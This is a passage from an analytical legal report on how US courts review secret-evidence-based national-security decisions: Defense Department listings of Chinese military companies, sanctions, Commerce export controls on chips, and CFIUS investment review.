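On August 18, 2026, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v United States Department of Defense*. Judge Garcia (2026), who had also written the *DJI* opinion, explained that Hesai had made the argument DJI forfeited, which was that federal law automatically excludes listed companies from certain contracts and funding. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted, because losing the right to compete was enough.

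Before listing a company, the department must now tell it that it plans to do so, give it the unclassified material the Secretary intends to rely on, and allow it a real chance to respond. The court took these requirements from its decisions, beginning in 2001, on groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, it had already applied them to a presidential order against a foreign investor.

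One of the government's two main objections was that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new entities. That risk could justify delay in some cases, but the court wanted a specific explanation of why it would arise in this one. Hesai is publicly traded, and it was already on the list when the department decided to relist it, so it already knew that officials were interested in it.

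The government also argued that any violation was harmless because Hesai had not said what further evidence it would have offered. The court replied that it could not assume a response would have made no difference. A company that has not seen the case against it will struggle to say what it would have submitted in reply, so requiring it to do so would defeat most challenges to secret decisions.

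However, Hesai's right covers only unclassified material, so its value depends on how much the government classifies. If DJI had had the same right in 2024, the department could have sent it only the heading of the second finding, because the rest was classified. The December 2024 amendment helps somewhat, because the public list must now give a justification for each company. DJI's entry in the June 2026 list is a paragraph long and names several alleged affiliations, including one with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. But a justification states a conclusion, and a company needs the underlying evidence to show that the conclusion is wrong.

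### Why both companies are still on the list

When a court sends an unlawful decision back to an agency, it can leave the decision in force in the meantime. The court did that in *Hesai*, as it had done in the terrorism cases out of concern for foreign policy and national security. The department had also listed Hesai again in June 2026, so canceling the 2024 listing would have achieved little. In *DJI*, the court did not consider whether to cancel the listing because it had not yet decided whether the listing was lawful. DJI was also on the June 2026 list, partly for new reasons.

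An annual list is hard to challenge in court. DJI's case took almost two years to reach an appeals ruling, and by then the department had replaced the listing at issue. The court held that both lawsuits could continue, partly because an old listing may still hurt a company's reputation and the department might repeat the same conduct. Even so, a company can win a ruling on one year's reasons and remain on the list because of the next year's.

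The court also deferred to the government in choosing a remedy. It did not accept the government's view of what the Constitution requires, but it accepted that security concerns justified leaving the label in place while officials corrected their mistake. Hesai's customers will still see the company on the public list.

### When a judge does open the file

Sanctions cases suggest what may happen if Friedman reads the secret report on DJI. In May 2022 the Treasury Department froze the American assets of Kamaluddin Nabizada, alleging that he had helped a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard sell oil. The department denied his request for reconsideration in 2024. On August 26, 2026, Judge Amir Ali upheld both decisions in *Nabizada v. Blinken* (Law.co, 2026).

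Nabizada could read the press release announcing the sanctions, and he said it contained several errors. It called him an Afghan diplomat in Moscow and linked him to a corruption scheme at Kabul Bank. He denied both claims. It also mentioned a company that he said he had left before it began supporting the Iranian force. He argued that if officials had made that many mistakes in public, a judge should not trust their secret evidence without letting the other side test it. He asked for unclassified summaries of the evidence, or for his lawyers to see it after getting security clearances.

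Ali refused. Treasury had explained in a later memorandum that it had not relied on any of the disputed facts. It had relied on the oil sales, and Ali found substantial evidence of them in the classified record. Officials also said they could not disclose more without seriously damaging national security, and Ali wrote that his reading of the file supported this. He added that Nabizada had never properly raised a due process claim, but concluded that such a claim would have failed anyway.

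Nabizada could examine some of the facts in detail, but the outcome depended on an allegation whose evidence he could not examine. He knew that Treasury accused him of negotiating prices and signing contracts for Iranian oil, but not who had said so or which shipments they meant. Appeals judges have recognized that the government can sometimes summarize the "who, what, when and where" of an accusation without exposing its sources, but Ali decided that Treasury had disclosed enough.

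Judges in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, had reached similar results before. In *Diegelmann v. Yellen* (2024), the judge read the classified record in private and upheld sanctions. In *Basengezi v. Gacki*, the judge also read the classified record in private and upheld a refusal to lift sanctions.

Private review has some value in these cases. An official who knows that a judge will read the file has a reason not to invent a justification, and the judge can check that the secret evidence concerns the same conduct as the public accusation. But nobody outside the government can tell whether Nabizada lost because the evidence was strong or because it seemed strong to a judge who heard no reply to it.

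### What a company can find when it can read the file

The Defense Department added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, to its Section 1260H list in June 2026 and published a one-sentence justification. WuXi sued three days after the department posted the list and obtained excerpts of the department's internal report, which relied on no classified intelligence. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing on August 7 while the case continued.

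The department's leading reason was that a Chinese state company owned 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. But the web pages it cited showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about $200,000 of its stock, or roughly 0.001% of the company. A 5.32% stake in WuXi would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the value of everything the fund owned.

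The department also misread a source in its other reasons. It said that WuXi had carried out studies with universities and a hospital tied to the Chinese military establishment. That source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory and named drug companies or other institutions as the approved applicants. One applicant was the University of Michigan. Boasberg observed that the university would also be a Chinese military company under the department's logic.

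Boasberg described his review as "extremely deferential", and WuXi won because it could compare the report with its sources, not because he made his own judgment of the security risk. If the department had classified the passage about the fund, Boasberg might still have caught the mistake alone, since it is plain enough once someone points it out. But the department had missed it while reading the same two web pages, and only WuXi had a strong reason to calculate what a 5.32% stake would have cost.

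Even the possibility of secret evidence can hurt a company that needs quick relief. The government cited *Strait Shipbrokers v. Blinken* (2021), in which a judge refused to suspend sanctions early in the litigation, partly because they might rest on "a dense, classified administrative record". Boasberg found that case different because the Defense Department had not suggested that any hidden material filled the gaps in its report on WuXi. By November 2026 the department had removed WuXi from the list under the court's order, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

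Boasberg relied in part on *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a case about an older list of Chinese military companies in which Americans could not invest. The department had cited the phone maker's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and a state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the ban on investing in Xiaomi and wrote, according to Donohue, that he was "somewhat skeptical that weighty national security interests" were at stake. Two months later the department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. Contreras also ruled for Luokung, a mapping technology company, finding that its listing was probably unreasoned and beyond the department's authority.

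### Deciding without the secret evidence

Courts sometimes avoid the problem by ruling on public evidence alone. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked the right of China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, to provide phone service in the United States. The government had both classified and unclassified evidence. In *China Telecom v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation without relying on the classified evidence because it found the unclassified evidence sufficient.

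The Supreme Court did the same in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law banning the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government submitted classified evidence about the danger, but the Court upheld the law using only the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider evidence the government had kept from TikTok and its lawyers. He wrote that attempts to introduce secret evidence raise "obvious constitutional concerns".

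Gorsuch wrote only for himself, so his opinion does not bind other courts. He also did not say what a court should do when the public evidence is too weak to decide the case. The Court did not need to address that because it thought the government's public evidence was strong enough.

The companies in both cases lost, but to arguments they had been able to answer. Friedman tried to treat DJI the same way, but the appeals court reversed him because the Secretary of Defense had given no public reason for one of the findings against DJI, whereas the FCC's public reasons could stand on their own. TikTok was challenging an act of Congress, to which the *Chenery* rule does not apply, so the Court was not limited to reasons an agency had written down. A judge reviewing an agency's decision can decide without the secret evidence only if the agency has explained its decision publicly.

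This gives agencies some reason to declassify. An agency that publishes a sufficient explanation can win without asking a judge to rely on secret evidence, and the company loses its best procedural complaint. If the agency hides its whole explanation, as the Defense Department did with DJI's supposed contribution, it risks a judge reading that explanation and finding it unconvincing.

### Are courts becoming less deferential?

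Donohue found in June 2026 that courts were deferring less on national security, and she based this partly on rulings issued since *Loper Bright* in 2024. In one of them, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash, software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. She also cites rulings that went the other way, including *Diegelmann* and *Goetz v. Palluconi* (2025), where a judge said courts must respect the government's factual inferences in international affairs.

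The rulings of August 2026 came after her article and mostly support it. Within two weeks, WuXi won an injunction, DJI won a partial reversal, and Hesai won a new constitutional protection for listed companies. The government stressed national security in all three cases, but the judges still made it follow ordinary rules about evidence, explanation or notice.

*Nabizada* came eight days after *Hesai* and points to the limit of Donohue's argument. The challengers won on issues they could see and argue about, such as the meaning of a statute, a missing explanation, a lack of notice, or a misread web page. The government won the three sanctions cases in which a judge read and relied on secret evidence. The judges may have been right each time. But the trend Donohue describes does not seem to extend to whether secret evidence is true, and it is hard to see how it could while only one side can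 address that question.

It is also unclear how much of this is new. *Xiaomi* came three years before *Loper Bright*, *Hesai* applies a rule from 2001 to a different list, and *Chenery* dates from the 1940s. Courts may simply be applying old requirements to a kind of decision that companies seldom challenged before. There are too few rulings to tell, and most of them come from one courthouse in Washington.

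Counting rulings also misses the cases that end early. Donohue notes that the department removed two semiconductor companies, Gowin in 2021 and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment in 2024, after they sued but before a judge ruled. The government may have doubted its evidence, or it may have preferred not to defend it in public. Either way, the lawsuits succeeded without producing a ruling that other companies could cite.

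Alibaba's challenge, filed on June 23, 2026, will bring the issue before a court in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* describes the case as ongoing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Judge Eumi Lee had ordered the Defense Department not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company under a rule that made lobbyists choose between listed Chinese companies and American defense contractors. The order applies while she considers Alibaba's motion, and the company otherwise stays on the list.

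## Export controls: why decisions about chips and computing power are hard to challenge

WuXi AppTec won its injunction because all three of the Defense Department's reasons were factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's (2026) summary of the ruling. If the Commerce Department had put WuXi on its Entity List for the same reasons, WuXi would almost certainly have lost, because the judge could not have asked whether they were true.

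The Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive specified American technology without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also governs export licenses and the general rules on who may buy advanced chips. Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under this act from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge generally cannot test the evidence against a company on the Entity List, even though the company can lose its supply of American chips. A judge can test the evidence against a company on the Defense Department's list, although that listing mainly harms the company's government business and reputation.

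### Rules that take effect before anyone can comment

BIS can make a binding rule without first publishing a proposal. It often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately, and then invites comments. BIS may revise the rule in response, but an exporter cannot sue it under the APA for ignoring a comment. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions and the section after them do require the president to give one Senate committee and one House committee advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons.

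In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more. This "Affiliates Rule" took effect on September 29, one day before its publication, and American exporters had no chance to object beforehand. Six weeks later BIS suspended it for a year, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The administration had promised the suspension in a trade deal with China, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025).

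### How BIS decides a license

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, and other departments also review the application. The act's licensing provisions (*Administration of export controls* in the U.S. Code) call for quick decisions and "transparency to applicants" about an application's status and the reason for any denial. Congress suggested 30 days as a normal processing time but did not make it binding.

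BIS sets a starting point for reviewing each kind of export. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant has to give officials a reason to approve the export, while "case-by-case review" has no default answer. In both cases, the decision depends heavily on what officials believe the buyer will do with the product, and they often base that belief on intelligence.

If BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days of deciding. BIS's *Denial of license applications* lists what the letter must contain, including the legal basis for the denial and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The letter must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. BIS is therefore most likely to leave out the considerations that an applicant most needs to answer.

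The applicant can reply and negotiate. If BIS still refuses, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the official who runs BIS. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives the Under Secretary a great deal of freedom:

- The Under Secretary can grant or refuse an informal hearing, and courtroom rules of evidence do not apply there.
- The Under Secretary can consult anyone and consider any information, with no duty to show it to the applicant.
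- The decision must come in writing, with reasons, "within a reasonable time". It is final.
- The denial stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

An appeal can be worthwhile because the Under Secretary may correct a junior official's mistake or accept a condition that the staff rejected. But the agency that made the decision also hears the appeal, and the applicant still cannot read its file on the case.

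### How a company gets onto the Entity List, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members represent the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list when all the others vote to remove it.

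To add a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone. The standard is low, but a hunch does not meet it. BIS then publishes the listing with a short explanation. The regulations give the company no right to see the evidence or respond beforehand.

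A company on the Entity List can write to the committee's chair to request removal, and BIS will send it the committee's decision. The company cannot appeal a refusal to the Under Secretary, because the appeal rules exclude decisions on removal from the list. An exporter can therefore appeal within the agency when BIS refuses a single shipment, but a company facing a near-total cutoff cannot.

Removals from the list are rare. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports 143 additions from March through October 2025, one removal that November, and no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. Nobody outside the government knows how many companies petitioned or what they said, so these figures do not show that the committee ignores good petitions.

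### Three protections for BIS's decisions

The broadest protection is the exemption from the APA, which covers its requirements for rulemaking and formal hearings as well as its right to sue. The two exceptions both concern civil penalties. Before BIS fines a company for breaking the export rules, the company can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. As a result, a company facing a fine for shipping chips without permission can get a formal hearing, but one that was wrongly refused permission cannot. Few companies would break the law to get a hearing, since a willful violation is a crime. The National Academies found that under an older export statute, too, it was far easier to get a court to review enforcement actions than administrative decisions.

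The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must keep export licensing information from the public, including applications, licenses, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations. The Secretary of Commerce can release this information after finding that release is in the national interest, and congressional committees can obtain it on request. Confidentiality protects businesses as well as the government, because an application can reveal a company's customers, prices and plans to its rivals. But it also prevents applicants from finding out how BIS treated similar applications, so a company that suspects favoritism has trouble proving it.

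The remaining protection applies if a case reaches court, where BIS can give classified information to the judge alone. Congress wrote the equivalent provisions for sanctions and the Section 1260H list into statutes, but BIS wrote this one itself, in *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), citing the executive order on classification as its authority. BIS took no public comment, reasoning that none was needed because the rule made no substantive change. The rule explicitly gives nobody a right to go to court.

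The best argument for keeping courts out of export licensing is that exports are hard to undo. If a judge suspended a license denial while a lawsuit was pending, the exporter could ship thousands of chips in a week, and the government would gain little from winning a year later. This is a good reason to stop judges from suspending denials early in a case, but a much weaker reason to stop them from ever deciding whether a denial made sense, since the chips can stay in the warehouse until the ruling.

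### The spinning mill that could not contest the facts

Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a cotton spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, brought the leading case on the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed it and ten other Chinese companies in July 2020, saying that Changji used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. Changji denied this, petitioned for relief, and sued. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would suspend the listing during the case.

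Because of the exemption, Changji could not use the APA and had to rely on *ultra vires* review. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) set out three requirements for this review. The bar on ordinary review must be implied rather than express, there must be no other way to bring the claim, and the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The export act's exemption is express, so the claim seems to fail the first requirement, but Katsas decided the case on the third.

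Changji made a respectable argument that the Secretary of Commerce could not put a company on the list for abusing human rights. The act directs the Secretary to list foreign threats in line with a particular set of policies, which cover weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear elsewhere in the act, as a reason for export controls generally.

Katsas answered by citing another provision, which lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act unless the law prohibits it. The act did not require the Secretary to list human rights abusers, but it did not forbid it. Changji's lawyers had also conceded at oral argument that the Secretary could probably create a separate list for such companies. In an ordinary case, Changji might have won by persuading the judges that its reading was better, but here it had to show that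 the government's reading was plainly forbidden. The court also deferred further to the government because the statute concerned foreign policy and national security.

Changji also argued that the department had not met its own standard of "specific and articulable facts". Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation, rather than a statute, could ever count as *ultra vires*. Even if it could, he wrote, this kind of review gave the court "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". BIS must have specific facts before it lists a company, but under this ruling the company has almost no way to make a court check that those facts exist.

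American companies face the same obstacle. FedEx sued over BIS's practice of holding shipping companies liable for illegal exports without proof that they knew what was in the package. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against it in *Federal Express v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), and the D.C. Circuit agreed eleven days before it decided *Changji*. FedEx lost, as the mill did, even though it is a large American company with experienced lawyers and was contesting a legal rule rather than secret evidence.

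A challenger could argue that the Supreme Court's later decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, undermines the extra deference in *Changji*. But the Court then kept *ultra vires* review very narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, so the challenger would still need to show that the agency plainly violated a prohibition.

Changji had also claimed a violation of due process, but it did not base its request for an injunction on that claim, and the appeals court did not decide it. Due process is probably the most promising argument for a listed company. In *Hesai* the same court required notice and a chance to respond before the Defense Department lists a company. A company on the Entity List could ask for the same, if it can show that the listing takes away a protected interest. It may also have to show a connection to the United States.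 In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the country had no constitutional rights. A chipmaker with an American subsidiary and bank accounts could show that connection more easily than a mill in Xinjiang.

### The 553 pages on YMTC

The exemption covers most of the APA but not the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still sue BIS for records. Husch Blackwell, a law firm representing the Chinese memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), did so after BIS put YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List in December 2022. In September 2023 the firm requested the final proposals given to the End-User Review Committee in support of the listings. It sued a year later with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024).

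BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more. In October 2025 Judge John Bates, who had also ruled in the FedEx case, rejected both of the government's arguments for withholding the rest. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) describes his reasons.

BIS argued that the material was classified top secret and that its release would cause grave damage, but it did not explain how. Bates called this a "mere recitation" and required more. BIS also relied on the provision that keeps licensing information confidential, which it read as covering anything derived from or directly related to what the committee had gathered. Bates found this reading too broad. He said the information must have been submitted or obtained in connection with an activity like those the act lists, and he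 could not tell whether the committee's own memoranda contained such information. He also pointed out that Commerce had once asked Congress to exempt "all information" submitted under an earlier export law, and that Congress had refused.

YMTC's lawyers did not get the file. Bates denied both sides' requests for judgment and declined, at that stage, to read the documents himself. The government could try again with a better explanation, and the court does not appear to have published a later ruling. But the decision stops BIS from treating every internal paper about a listing as secret by statute, so officials have to justify keeping particular material secret.

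Even if YMTC's lawyers won access to the whole file, they could do little with it. If the file showed that the committee had confused YMTC with another company, a court still could not cancel the listing under *Changji*, because the mistake would be a factual error. The lawyers could attach the page to a petition for removal, or give it to a member of Congress or a reporter. A petition has a better chance when the lawyers know the real accusation and don't have to guess at it, but removal still requires every department's vote.

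### Renting chips from abroad

The same protections now cover a rule that affects much of the world's cloud industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. BIS put the rule into effect on November 19, 2026, to limit this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works.

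The rule restricts the rental indirectly. Suppliers need a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world when they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. Linked data centers count together. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived.

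BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". They may have to decide whether to drop a major customer before BIS has responded to any comments.

This deadline seems the most legally doubtful part of the rule. The act gives BIS power over exports and transfers, and an operator could argue that it is neither exporting nor transferring chips when it keeps renting out ones it already owns. But winning that argument might not help much. The stated consequence is future restrictions, which BIS could impose by refusing the operator's next license or putting it on the Entity List. Courts will barely review either decision, so a cautious operator might comply with a demand it believes is unlawful.

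Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. A company could normally ask a court what the old rules meant, but here it may have to wait until BIS accuses it of a violation.

It is also unclear who should answer for the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. This is not obviously unlawful, because the act lets other departments take part in export controls. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason was contrived. The plaintiffs had obtained documents suggesting that officials had decided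 to add the question before looking for a reason. An exporter that suspects something similar here has no APA claim, and it cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the council's files because the D.C. Circuit has held that the council is not subject to it.

BIS had also been changing chip policy without issuing rules. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that also covered some model weights. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in guidance that one older requirement, covering chip exports to Chinese-headquartered companies located in other countries, had been in force all along (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has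 Limits*, 2026). An exporter that had assumed otherwise could have been breaking the law for a year.

### Selling chips to China on private terms

The government has also bargained with individual chipmakers. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. In December he said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers there, with 25% going to the government.

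In January 2026, BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the product, that making chips for China will not use up manufacturing capacity needed for American customers, and that the Chinese recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

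The rule shows what every applicant has to certify, but BIS can also attach conditions to individual licenses, which are confidential. Outsiders cannot compare the terms given to two chipmakers, or see which Chinese customers the government approved and why, unless officials or the companies disclose this information.

The reported payments raise a legal problem that does not depend on secret intelligence. Under the act, "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application, which is the kind of specific prohibition *Changji* requires. The Constitution also bars taxes on exports. The government could answer that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering an application, or that the companies offered it voluntarily. It may also have found another way to collect the money. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain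 advanced chips entering the United States, and the testing requirement means that chips bound for China enter the country first.

A court may never hear either side's argument. The chipmakers know the terms but have little reason to sue the agency that grants the licenses they want, and outsiders who might want to sue do not know what the terms are.

In a prosecution for smuggling Nvidia chips, Judge Kenneth Hoyt of the federal court in Houston ordered the Justice Department to produce internal administration materials about the president's deals on chip sales to China. He withdrew that demand on June 15, 2026, in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Criminal defendants usually have a stronger claim to the government's evidence than companies in civil suits, so an exporter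 who asked for the same materials in a civil suit would probably do no better.

### A cloud company is refused a license

Suppose a Texas cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia. It wants to add 2,000 chips as powerful as the H100 and rent them to the Singapore branch of a Chinese online retailer. That number is more than twice the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the company applies for a license.

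While officials review the application, an intelligence agency sends them a classified report that a Chinese military laboratory uses the retailer's account. The report is wrong because the laboratory is a customer of another company with a similar name. The officials have no reason to doubt the report, so they decide to refuse the application.

In its letter to the cloud company, BIS cites the new rule and says the export would pose an unacceptable risk of military use, but does not mention the laboratory. BIS says it would reconsider if the company dropped the retailer as a customer. The company responds with two years of billing records showing ordinary retail work. The records don't help, because officials assume a military user would hide behind ordinary work. If BIS had named the laboratory, the company could have checked its account records and found no match.

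BIS could have prevented this. The act allows the Commerce Department to share classified information with companies to help them comply with export controls, and to give security clearances to the employees who handle compliance. A cleared compliance officer could have read the report and noticed the wrong name. But Congress created these briefings to help companies avoid dangerous customers. The department decides whether to offer one, and an applicant disputing a denial has no right to it.

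The company appeals to the Under Secretary, who reads the classified report, finds it convincing, and upholds the refusal. If the company then goes to court, its possible claims fare very differently:

- **BIS was wrong about the customer.** This is the company's real complaint, and it fails. The APA does not apply, and *ultra vires* review does not reach factual mistakes.
- **BIS did not explain itself.** The act calls for transparency about the reason for a denial, so a letter with no reason at all might be unlawful. But BIS gave a reason, however vague, and its own regulation lets it withhold the details.
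- **The rule exceeds the act.** A court could hear this claim, but the company would have to identify something the act clearly forbids. Since the company wants to ship new chips, BIS is regulating an export, which is what the act is for.
- **BIS denied due process.** A court could hear this too. The difficulty is showing that the company lost something it already had. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The company would have a better claim if BIS had revoked a license on which it had already relied to build the data center.
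- **BIS was punishing the company for something else.** If officials refused the license because the company's chief executive had criticized the president, that could violate the First Amendment, and the APA exemption would not clearly bar the claim. The company would need evidence of the motive, and most of that evidence would be in the government's files.

If one of the constitutional claims goes forward, BIS can show the report to the judge alone. The judge might learn about the laboratory, but would be no more likely than the officials to know that the laboratory came from another company's customer list. Under *Hesai*, even a successful due process claim would give the company only the unclassified material.

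The company's most practical choice is probably to drop the retailer and apply again. It gets its chips, and BIS never finds out that the report was wrong. Officials may even count this as a success, since the suspicious customer is gone.

### The customer and the competitor

The Texas company at least receives a letter, but the retailer in Singapore may receive nothing, because BIS corresponds with the applicant. The appeal rules are open to "any person directly and adversely affected", which might include the retailer, but its 45 days to appeal would run from the date on the notice BIS sent to the applicant. The retailer knows best whether a military laboratory uses its account, yet it depends on its supplier to tell it about the refusal and to argue on its behalf, and the supplier can find another customer more easily than it can challenge BIS.

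The retailer's legal position is also worse. Without property or a presence in the United States, it may have no due process rights. If the government later puts it on the Entity List because of the same report, the retailer can petition for removal, but it will have to respond to a short public explanation rather than the report itself. It can still buy chips elsewhere, which limits the harm to the retailer but also weakens the case for the control, since BIS has no control over a customer that switches to Chinese chips.

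Now suppose BIS grants a license to a competing cloud company for a very similar sale. The Texas company has no right to see that license, the application or any conditions. It might hear about the sale from a customer and suspect that its rival agreed to pay the government or had better connections. Under the APA, a company can often challenge a decision by showing that the agency treated similar cases differently without explaining why. The Texas company can't make that argument, and the records it would need to compare the two cases are confidential.

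Courts sometimes let a business sue over a benefit that the government unlawfully gave its rival, because losing sales is an injury. The Texas company could use that principle to challenge a forbidden licensing fee, and it would have a motive to sue that the company paying the fee lacks. It would first have to prove that the payment was a condition of the license. An official's public boast might be enough to begin with. But if the terms stay in the licensing file, the company may not know that it has a case.

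## Foreign investment review: confidential bargaining and presidential orders that courts may not review

An exporter that BIS turns down at least receives a written refusal, but a foreign investor that wants to buy into an American company usually bargains with the government in private. The talks end in a clearance, a confidential contract or an abandoned deal. On the rare occasions when the president blocks a deal, the law bars courts from reviewing the findings behind the order.

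The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts foreign investment reviews. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. CFIUS can examine any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, along with some smaller stakes in businesses that involve critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* defines control broadly, as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether exercised or not exercised".

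### Who knows what at each step

Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires some, for example when a foreign government has a substantial interest in a buyer that is acquiring a large stake in a sensitive business. Companies file because a clearance gives them a "safe harbor", a near-guarantee that the government will not reopen the deal. The government can call in an uncleared deal at any time, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). The parties can send a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice.

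Once companies file, CFIUS knows their plans and owners, while the public may not know that a filing exists. The statute (50 U.S.C. 4565(c)) exempts the filings from the Freedom of Information Act and forbids officials to make them public. It allows disclosure for court proceedings, to Congress, to other government bodies and allied governments, and when the parties agree. The rule restrains only officials, so companies can describe their own deal unless they have promised not to.

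In its published defense of the rule, CFIUS argues that publicity could harm the companies commercially and that promising confidentiality encourages them to file before closing. These are good reasons to protect a pending deal, but weaker reasons to hide conditions that a company has been operating under for five years.

The companies will not see the next document, in which the Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat that the deal poses. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* allowed 30 days for this analysis. CFIUS considers the threat together with the American business's vulnerabilities and the consequences if someone exploited them. The companies can argue well about vulnerability because they know their own technology, but they are in a poor position to argue about the threat, which depends largely on intelligence about the buyer.

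CFIUS has 45 days for its initial review and can then investigate for up to 45 more, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Officials send the companies questions, from which the companies try to infer the officials' concern. If CFIUS finds a risk that it thinks conditions could fix, the two sides negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract that limits what the investor may do. The companies don't see the threat analysis behind the contract, so they cannot easily tell whether a lighter condition would have been enough.

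If no conditions would resolve the security risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president with a report and a recommendation. The president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision, but does not have to publish the report. To block a deal, the president must find "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security, and conclude that other laws do not give adequate power to address the threat.

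If the companies sue, section 4565(e)(1) bars courts from reviewing the president's findings and the decision to block a deal. Under (e)(2), anyone challenging a CFIUS or presidential action must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. An appeals court does not ordinarily hold trials or oversee the exchange of evidence, so a company that suspects an improper motive has little chance to question witnesses about it. Under (e)(3), if the court decides that it needs classified or privileged material to resolve the case, the government submits that material to the judges alone. This wording is stricter than that of the sanctions law, which lets officials choose whether to submit such material, though here too the government may still be able to invoke the state secrets privilege.

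### The wind farms beside a bombing range

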